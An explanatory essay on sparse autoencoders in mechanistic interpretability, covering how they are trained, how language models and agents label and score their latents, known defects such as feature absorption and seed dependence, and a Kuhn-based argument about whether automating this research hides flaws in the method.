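# Automating Sparse Autoencoder Research While the Method Is Disputed

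## How sparse autoencoders and automated labelling work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into many separate units called *latents*. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that a person can read off what the model is processing at any moment. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. One SAE can have a hundred thousand latents or several million, and none of them comes with a name, so researchers have other language models write the names. This is called "automated labelling" or "auto-interpretation". Automation keeps increasing the number of labelled latents while researchers dispute whether latents match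 the concepts that a model really uses.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. In some parts of the network, each number is the output of one neuron. The obvious way to interpret such a vector is to examine one neuron at a time.

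Interpreting a model one neuron at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an older vision model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called "polysemantic", and knowing that one is active narrows down the input very little.

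SAEs rest on two hypotheses about why this happens, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains both. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each feature, meaning a concept or property of the input, as a direction in its activation space. If feature 1 has strength x₁ and direction W₁, feature 2 has strength x₂ and direction W₂, and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … In the best-known illustration, which uses word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender were a direction in the space.

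According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can also hold more features than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a large space has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear to be slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in directions that were not perpendicular, despite the interference.

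Packing features together works if they are rare enough that they are seldom active at the same time. Suppose the five features sit evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, its two neighbours each read cos 72°, about 0.31, and the network can remove that by ignoring small values. If features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 2, which lies between them but is inactive, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Features 1 and 3 each read only 0.19, because they point mostly away from each other, so the network would get the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues showed this effect of rarity in toy networks, but said it is unclear how much of it carries over to real ones.

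### The autoencoder in formulas

If a model has packed many rare features into few dimensions, one might try to unpack them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write the method in two lines. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent strengths f, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

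f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The vector x has n numbers and f has M numbers, with M much larger than n. The function σ sets most entries of f to zero and keeps the rest positive. Column i of the matrix W_dec is the direction of latent i, and entry i of f is that latent's strength on the current token. The columns together form the *dictionary*. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for these learned directions to distinguish them from the features that the language model itself may represent. Many other papers, including several below, use "feature" for both.

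Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b to make the following loss small over billions of tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the number of latents active on the token, called L0, multiplied by a constant λ. Training pushes the network to reconstruct activation vectors from few active latents, without specifying which concepts those latents should represent.

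Versions of the SAE differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small. Early SAEs, and those in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), penalize the sum of the active latents' strengths instead of their number (the L1 penalty). This makes training easier, but it also pulls down the strengths of active latents. The network could also reduce the penalty without activating fewer latents, by shrinking every strength and lengthening the decoder columns to match. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. A "TopK" SAE keeps only the K strongest latents on each token. Lieberum and colleagues use a "JumpReLU", which gives each latent its own threshold and sets strengths below it to zero, leaving the rest unchanged.

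A tiny case with invented numbers shows the two terms of the loss pulling against each other. Let activation vectors have two dimensions and let the dictionary have three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Set λ to 0.1 and the offsets to zero, and let the encoder measure how far the vector extends along each direction. For the vector (1.3, 1.5) the readings are 1.3, 1.5 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98. There are several ways to turn these readings into a reconstruction:

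| Active latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (2.49, 3.08) | 3.92 | 0.3 | 4.22 |
| First and second | (1.30, 1.50) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Third only | (1.19, 1.58) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

The third latent alone is the better choice, even though the first two together would reconstruct the vector exactly. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.6 on every latent selects it, because only its value, 1.98, exceeds the threshold. The threshold also removes interference. For the vector (2, 0), the third latent has a value of 1.2 only because its direction partly overlaps with the first latent's, and the threshold sets that value to zero.

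In real SAEs the proportions are more extreme. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionaries didn't capture all of the model's activity. Google's next release was designed for between 10 and 150 active latents per token, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

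### From a latent to a scored label

Training gives each latent a direction and activation strengths, but a person still has to work out what the latent represents, if anything. The usual evidence is the text that activates it. For example, one latent in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent dictionary is most active on passages that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and weakly active on passages about other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

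Researchers used models to label neurons before they used them to label SAE latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write explanations for neurons. OpenAI's announcement of the same title released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Later that year Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and applied the same idea to its latents. The best-documented open version is the three-step pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

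**Collecting texts.** The pipeline runs a language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of ordinary text, in windows of 256 tokens, and records where each latent is active. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the sample, but only 1% were never active on text closer to the SAE's training data.

To label each latent, a second model (Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiments) receives 40 passages of 32 tokens each. The prompt marks the active tokens and lists their activation strengths after each passage. The model then writes a short description of what the passages have in common. Labels based only on the passages where the latent is strongest are specific but fail on weaker cases. Using passages from the whole range of strengths gives labels that cover more cases but can be too vague to be useful.

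Take an invented latent, and suppose these are four of its passages:

| Passage | Most active word | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| a fine for every overdue book | overdue | 9.2 |
| the rent was three weeks late | late | 7.0 |
| two invoices still unpaid after sixty days | unpaid | 6.1 |
| she had missed the deadline for the form | missed | 1.8 |

A model might label the latent "words about lateness", which is too broad because it also covers delayed trains, on which the latent is inactive. "Overdue library books" is too narrow because it leaves out overdue rent. Suppose the model settles on "words saying that a payment or a return is past its due date".

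The label score measures how well someone could predict where the latent is active from the label alone. The original method, *simulation*, comes from Bills and colleagues. A scoring model reads the label and a passage and guesses the latent's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths. For example, suppose the true strengths on "the rent was three weeks late" are 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 7, and the guesses are 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 8. The scorer wrongly gave "rent" some weight and missed "weeks", but it found the peak at "late", and the correlation is 0.91. A real score pools many passages.

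*Detection* is an easier task, in which the scorer judges only whether a whole passage activates the latent. In a July 2024 blog post on an earlier version of the pipeline, EleutherAI drew 50 active passages per latent, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random passages on which the latent was inactive. Suppose the scorer, given the label about due dates, accepts 41 of the 50 active passages (82%) and rejects 19 of the 20 inactive ones (95%). The balanced accuracy is the average of those two rates, 88.5%. The averaging matters because a scorer that accepted every passage would be right on 50 of 70 (71%), but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

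*Fuzzing* tests a label at the level of tokens. The scorer is given passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. In "A fine for every overdue book", a mark on "overdue" is correct and a mark on "fine" is wrong. To take invented numbers, if the scorer accepts 44 of 50 correct passages (88%) but rejects only 9 of 20 wrong ones (45%), the score is the average, 66.5%. If a latent has a high detection score and a low fuzzing score, its label identifies the right kind of passage but not which words in it activate the latent. The 45% may be generous, since EleutherAI found that its scorer was very bad at recognising misplaced marks, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model.

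Paulo and colleagues also test whether a label helps a model predict the active passages, whether a small text-embedding model can match the label to passages, and whether the label describes what happens to the output when researchers turn the latent up. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a contrastive test that doesn't use a written label. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes two sentences that differ in one concept, and the researchers pick a latent that is active on only one of them. Claude then sees other passages that activate the latent and has to say which of the two sentences activates it. The researchers developed the test because a "flower" latent might respond to one kind of flower and ignore another.

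Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgment. People rated how well 81 labels fitted the text that activated their latents, and the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This is decent agreement on a small sample. The human ratings cover only how well a label fits the text, which is also all the three scores are meant to measure.

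### Scale and cost

Automation became necessary because dictionaries grew faster than anyone could read them. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported more than 4,000 latents from a layer of 512 neurons, few enough for a patient team to read. A dictionary of 34 million latents followed seven months later, although about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gemma Scope, also from 2024, contains more than 400 SAEs in its main release, many with 131,000 latents, and more than 30 million latents in total. At five minutes per latent, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 60 years to read 1.5 million of them.

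EleutherAI's post of July 2024 put a price on having models do that job instead. Labelling and scoring 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against roughly $200,000 with earlier methods. Most of the saving came from the scoring. Simulation needs a guess for every token, while detection and fuzzing need a yes or no for each passage. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each:

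| Scoring method | With Llama 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass per passage | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The form of simulation that takes less compute needs the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the best closed models did not offer.

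These are 2024 prices for 2024 models and are now out of date. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to run the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues on 540 latents, with $5 going to writing labels and $45 to scoring them. That is about nine cents per latent, compared with less than one cent in either of EleutherAI's estimates. The number of passages and the choice of model can easily account for a gap of that size, so the two figures do not show that prices rose. In both years, scoring a label could cost far more than writing one. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing at $200 per million latents, while detection scoring in the table above comes to $5,880 per million with the cheaper model.

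The dictionaries kept growing too. Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with up to a million latents in a single SAE. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total.

### What agents add

The pipeline described so far writes a label once and then grades it. A person who doubted a label would instead write a sentence that should activate the latent if the label were right, test it, and change the label if the latent did not activate. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores for neuron labels went up when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations based on the results. The tools of 2026 make this loop the main procedure and use an agent to run it, meaning a language model that chooses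 its own next test.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent, which starts from one or more candidate labels for a latent. For each label, it writes 12 passages that should activate the latent and 12 matched passages that should not, runs them all through the language model, and grades the label on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It then proposes new versions based on where the label did worst. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports the latent as polysemantic and keeps both. One latent's first label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but after revision every leading label mentioned informal French. A second part of the system searches for latents that match a request, such as "find features related to Spanish".

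A revised label ranked first for about 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The comparison favors the agent because it sets up to four revised labels against a single first draft. If all five were equally good, one of the four revisions would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence than the percentages, since anyone can check it against the text.

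Most labels describe only what makes a latent active. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent, DAFI, that also finds out what effect the latent has, by raising its strength inside the model and checking which next words become more likely. For example, a latent can be active on words about cats and, when strengthened, make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely, so a full description includes both. Among latents for which DAFI had reliable descriptions of both the activating text and the effect, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. That figure relies on a language model as judge, though two human researchers who rated a sample of 40 latents agreed more than 90% of the time with its pass-or-fail verdicts on how the two descriptions connect.

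Another approach labels latents without using activating texts. The standard pipeline has to process a large body of text for every new SAE. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead insert a latent's decoder direction into a language model trained to describe such directions. For their largest model and the layer where it did best, the labels agreed with existing ones for a little over half of the latents in two broad samples. The existing labels came from activating texts and could themselves be wrong, so the test measures agreement between two procedures.

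Testing hypotheses takes many more tokens than writing a label once. DAFI used about 0.76 million tokens per latent, and Anthropic's general-purpose agent Claude Code used 13.3 million on the same job without a budget. Detection scoring on 100 passages takes about 17,000 per latent. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents, DAFI would use roughly 100 billion tokens and detection scoring a little over 2 billion. The agents have so far worked on much smaller sets, with 250 latents in the largest DAFI experiment and 1,600 in the largest test of InterpAgent.

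## Errors in a label, in a dictionary and in the paradigm

An agent that tests and rewrites labels can correct a wrong label, but not an SAE that learned the wrong latents or a mistaken belief about how language models store concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. When a description fails its test, according to the paper, researchers have to improve either the description or the breakdown. The paper also lists as an open problem that current ways of breaking networks down lack solid theoretical foundations. The method may therefore be unable to find the right parts, however well researchers apply it.

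A *label error* is a wrong description of one latent, and a better label corrects it. A *dictionary error* is a defect in one trained SAE, such as a missing concept or a concept split over several latents. Relabelling can't correct it, but retraining with more latents, different text or an adjusted loss might. A *paradigm-level error* is a false assumption behind the whole method. For example, the method assumes that a model's features are directions and that a sparse reconstruction will find them. If either assumption is false, neither relabelling nor retraining helps, and researchers need a different method.

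One way to sort an error is to try the easiest repair first, which is to look for a better label while keeping the same SAE. If no label fits, the next step is to train a different SAE with the same method. If every SAE has the same defect, the method's assumptions become suspect. One successful repair proves that an error was repairable, but even a hundred failed repairs may only mean that nobody has found the right one yet.

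### A label that is too broad

The label "words about lateness" is too broad for a latent that is active only for overdue payments and returns. This is a label error, and a narrower label corrects it.

With real latents, the same mismatch can be classed as a label error or a dictionary error. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with an uppercase "L". The label "starts with L" is too broad for either latent, and adding "lowercase" or "uppercase" corrects it. But a researcher who wanted a single latent for the letter would call this a dictionary error, since the SAE has split the concept in two. Chanin and colleagues don't think such splits are necessarily a problem, because both latents are easy to find and some people may prefer to have them separate.

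### A latent that misses some of its cases

Chanin and colleagues also found a worse defect, which they named *feature absorption*. They studied the first letters of words because the right answer is always known. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's.

In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Yet it was inactive on "short", which the model can spell and the probe classified correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation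 vector.

The researchers then checked whether the model relied on that contribution. Zeroing latent 1085 affected the model's first-letter answer far more than zeroing any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction before zeroing the latent, the effect almost disappeared.

Absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on data made from four features. When the features appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then made feature 1 (the child) appear only when feature 0 (the parent) did, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The parent's latent became inactive whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on the sum of both features' directions.

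The loss from the previous section explains why. In the toy data the parent is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. Suppose one dictionary keeps the two directions separate and another merges the parent's direction into the child's latent:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Active latents, separate | Active latents, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
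| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Average per input | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is lower for the merged one. Chanin and colleagues trained with the older L1 penalty, but merging lowers that too. With perpendicular directions of length 1, merging reduces the sum of the strengths on an input with both features from 2 to about 1.41.

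Absorption is an error in the dictionary, though it can look like a label error because a latent labelled "starts with S" does not activate on "short". A more accurate label, "starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words", would still leave the dictionary without a latent for the whole concept. An automated labeller is also unlikely to find the exceptions, because they are missing from the passages that activate the latent.

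Retraining is the next thing to try. Chanin and colleagues examined hundreds of SAEs, including some they trained on Qwen and Llama models, and found absorption in every one, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity is not enough, which makes absorption look like an error in the method. But changing the loss seems to help. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, write that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, seem to have made "substantial strides" on absorption, and describe the method as a fairly incremental change. If changes like this eventually remove absorption, it was a dictionary error. If they only reduce it, the sparsity objective may be wrong, which would be a paradigm-level error.

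### Readable latents that describe the text

In the hardest case, every latent has a sensible label, the labels predict where the latents are active, and the reconstruction is good, but the latents don't correspond to anything the model computes with. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, raise this possibility in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They distinguish features of the activations, which help explain the statistical structure of the activation vectors, from features of the model, which the model's computations use. They expect methods that look only at activations to find features of the activations.

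*Mech interp lacks good paradigms*, a LessWrong post, describes an example it credits to the researcher Jake Mendel. A model represents animals by two variables, leg length and tail length, in a world that contains only snakes, giraffes and dogs. An SAE would probably learn one latent for each animal. All three latents would be easy to label, but the dictionary would miss both variables that the model uses. The post suggests that SAEs may to some extent just cluster the data.

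Relabelling would not help here because the labels are correct. Retraining might help if the right SAE would have found leg length and tail length, but the loss does not favour them. Atticus Geiger, who studies causal methods in interpretability, blames the training data. In his talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, he objects that SAEs are trained only on the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and never on what happens when someone changes those activations. He compares this to "doing science without ever doing experiments". He wants the training data to include interventions, which would change the method as well as the training because it abandons the assumption that activations alone are enough.

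The Apollo argument is a warning that its authors don't claim to have proved. When a commenter called it suggestive but not a knockdown argument, one of them agreed and pointed to the word "may" in the title.

These cases show why the same symptom can come from two kinds of error. Smith and colleagues found that SAE latents were worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE worked as intended and the probe combined many concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE learned it badly, which better training might fix. The researchers write that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues", so they can't say with confidence which flaws future SAEs will still have. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe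 on a test like theirs. If he is right, the result may not reveal an error in the SAE.

### What Kuhn meant by a paradigm

The word "paradigm" in this sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn used the word loosely, and Wray's reading guide, *Thomas Kuhn, The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, separates three meanings. A paradigm can be a solved problem that serves as a template for others, as Kepler's elliptical orbit for Mars did for the orbits of other planets, moons and comets. It can be a theory, such as Newton's. In the broadest sense, it is the network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work, which Kuhn later called a "disciplinary matrix".

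SAE research has something like each part of a paradigm. *Towards Monosemanticity* served as a template, linear representation and superposition supply the theory, and the measures of a good SAE (sparsity, reconstruction and label scores) belong to the wider disciplinary matrix.

Kuhn thought that once a field has a paradigm, it enters "normal science", which he compared to solving puzzles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that scientists in this phase neither test their guiding theories nor try to confirm them, and that they ignore or explain away anomalies where they can. Kuhn defended this because, without a strong shared commitment, researchers would spend their time arguing over fundamentals and make little progress. A crisis comes when anomalies shake the field's confidence, for example by casting doubt on equipment that much of its work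 depends on. If a rival paradigm then replaces the old one, Kuhn calls the change a revolution.

People disagree about whether interpretability has a paradigm. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thought it had none when they wrote *Zoom In*, an early statement of the programme that led to SAEs. They found Kuhn's description of fields without a paradigm "eerily reminiscent of interpretability today", because researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results.

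Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of the mind through neural networks). It took from them the idea of representations spread across many neurons, sparse coding, and the practice of working out what a neuron does from the inputs that activate it. Within this paradigm he sees smaller ones, which he calls waves. The first studied individual neurons and ran into trouble when many of them turned out to be polysemantic. The second began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition* and produced SAEs. Sharkey thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025. His list of unsolved anomalies includes absorption, mixed results on practical tasks and the lack of a satisfactory definition of "feature".

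He also concedes that the question is subjective and that the field could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if seen as a branch of machine learning. Some of the dispute is about words. The researcher Adam Shai suggested in a comment that people who call the field pre-paradigmatic often mean that it has no *good* paradigm, and *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues just that. The post grades the linear representation hypothesis 2 out of 5 for generality, partly because any definition of a feature in terms of the model's representations becomes circular.

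The argument about automation requires only a community that shares assumptions, methods and measures of success and mostly doesn't re-examine them. Interpretability fitted that description better in 2024 than it does now, since people are openly questioning SAEs. Kuhn's account also poses a problem for the argument, because in his cycle normal science turns up the anomalies that lead to a crisis. More routine work could therefore bring a crisis sooner, as long as somebody notices the anomalies.

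### The argument in five premises

The case against handing SAE research to AI can be put as follows:

1. SAEs rest on disputed assumptions.
2. The scores that steer automated labelling stay high when those assumptions fail.
3. More labels therefore add output but little evidence about the assumptions.
4. Research agents pursue the goal they are given and do not question the method.
5. Human conceptual work is what exposes errors of this kind.

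The conclusion is that delegating the research hides paradigm-level errors.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. The first premise has the most support, including from Sharkey, Geiger and the Apollo researchers, but it is hard to test because the assumptions come in strong and weak versions. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* defines a feature as a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model, and the strong hypothesis as the claim that any mechanism can usefully be broken down into such features. Counterexamples could refute the strong version, but it adds that people often left the hypothesis vague, which makes it hard to disprove.

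Geiger points out that current pipelines label a latent only from examples that activate it, and he wants researchers to set their criteria for success in advance. These points come close to the second premise, but they don't establish that the scores stay high when the assumptions fail. Experiments on networks with random weights test that more directly.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a claim similar to the third premise, that work judged by metrics crowds out work judged by understanding. It criticises a turn towards practical tasks, though, rather than automated labelling. Smith and colleagues give related advice, recommending that SAE researchers spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and more on finding the method's limitations.

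The fourth premise applies to software what Kuhn wrote about people. If Kuhn was right, most human scientists don't question their method most of the time either, so delegation would make a difference only if agents questioned it even less. Sharkey's history gives the fifth premise some support, because in his account, researchers in a crisis turn to philosophy and debate fundamental assumptions. Absorption fits the fifth premise less well, because Chanin and colleagues found it by comparing latents with a probe on a task with known answers, and an agent could run that comparison if told to.

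The premises can fail separately. If label scores drop when the assumptions are false, the second premise fails, and ordinary automated labelling would reveal the problem without philosophical argument. The third premise mostly follows from the second, but it could fail alone if a very large set of labels revealed patterns that no single score shows. The fourth might hold for an agent told to raise label scores but not for the same agent told to find out whether latents match features. The fifth is false if automatic tests can expose the errors, and it would also be doubtful if human researchers missed them just as often.

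The conclusion also depends on a step that isn't among the five. Delegation hides errors only if it leads people to do less conceptual work. A researcher who no longer has to read latents might stop thinking about what latents are, or might use the extra time to think about it more.

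## Whether sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses

The first premise of the argument is that SAEs rest on disputed assumptions. At least five assumptions lie behind the hope that a dictionary lists a model's concepts:

1. The model has a definite set of concepts.
2. Each concept is a direction in activation space.
3. Only a few of the concepts are present on any one token.
4. Minimising the training loss recovers those directions.
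5. A short human phrase can name each of them.

Most experiments test several of these at once. For example, if two SAEs divide the same activations differently, minimizing the loss may not have produced the right set of concepts, or there may be no right set.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a "canonical" set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be split into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents.

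Their first method, stitching, copies a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Trying every combination would take too much computing, so they classified latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

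The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close match in the SAE with 768. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on the rest. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52, so the smaller SAE was missing something. The same pattern held on average across all 657 latents.

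An incomplete list of concepts is not a serious problem by itself, because anyone who wants a complete one can train a bigger SAE. But a bigger SAE can have latents for combinations of concepts instead of for the concepts themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two latents. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although the model has only six concepts.

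To see whether real SAEs do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, German things and words starting with a capital E, among others, and one for the Android operating system into latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

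The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so its decompositions miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. It is also an SAE, so any tendency of SAEs to split things artificially would affect its results too. The better evidence is that its latents resemble those of a similar-sized SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. When the researchers replaced one set of directions with the other and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse.

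Dictionaries of different sizes describe the same activations at different levels of detail, and none of the sizes tested was the right one. The researchers studied two fairly small language models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of latents. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, since a model could have a definite set of concepts that SAEs miss.

### Basic units of meaning

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) brings SAEs into a long-running philosophical debate over whether meanings have basic parts. Grindrod has defended holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to fit this view because they place words with similar meanings close together. SAE latents suggest a rival picture, in which "king" is a sum of parts such as masculine, royal and leader.

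One argument for the rival picture, that latents are parts of the activation vector, is that their sum reproduces it. Grindrod answers that if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, many columns would be interchangeable, and we could rebuild many words from a stock of them. But we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean.

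Grindrod then looks at which latents are active on "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, in the one-layer model from *Towards Monosemanticity*. Only four are noticeably active. One responds to forms of "grow", and the others to words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs about the body. The first contributes the most, and the rest add details about how the sentence uses the word. Grindrod chose this example to favour the rival picture, since most tokens have more active latents, some of which are hard to interpret. Grindrod concludes that latents are further units of meaning alongside words, with their own positions in the same network of similarities.

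The argument is about word meaning, so it has limited bearing on the first assumption. A model might represent word meanings by their relations and still compute with definite variables, such as whether a bracket is still open. Grindrod's proposal also has an unresolved problem, because between any two directions there is always a third, so the network would have infinitely many members unless most directions mean nothing. Grindrod relies on intuition to rule out most directions, pointing out that nobody expects a meaningful latent halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems". That is reasonable for this pair, but Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as "tall", look continuous.

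### Different random seeds

If the training loss recovers a definite set of directions, training twice should recover the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

Two SAEs could learn the same latents in a different order, so the researchers matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is lenient because it allows directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart, but two random directions in a space with hundreds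 of dimensions would almost always be close to perpendicular.

SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to show a good latent without a counterpart, and shared latents scored higher on average. Still, it means that any one training run misses concepts that another would have found.

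Overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training, and older SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. This may explain why earlier work looked more reassuring. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training runs were robust to a change of seed across several layers and sparsity settings. Paulo and Belrose also mention earlier GPT-2 results in which SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents, but note that those SAEs were smaller and used the older L1 penalty.

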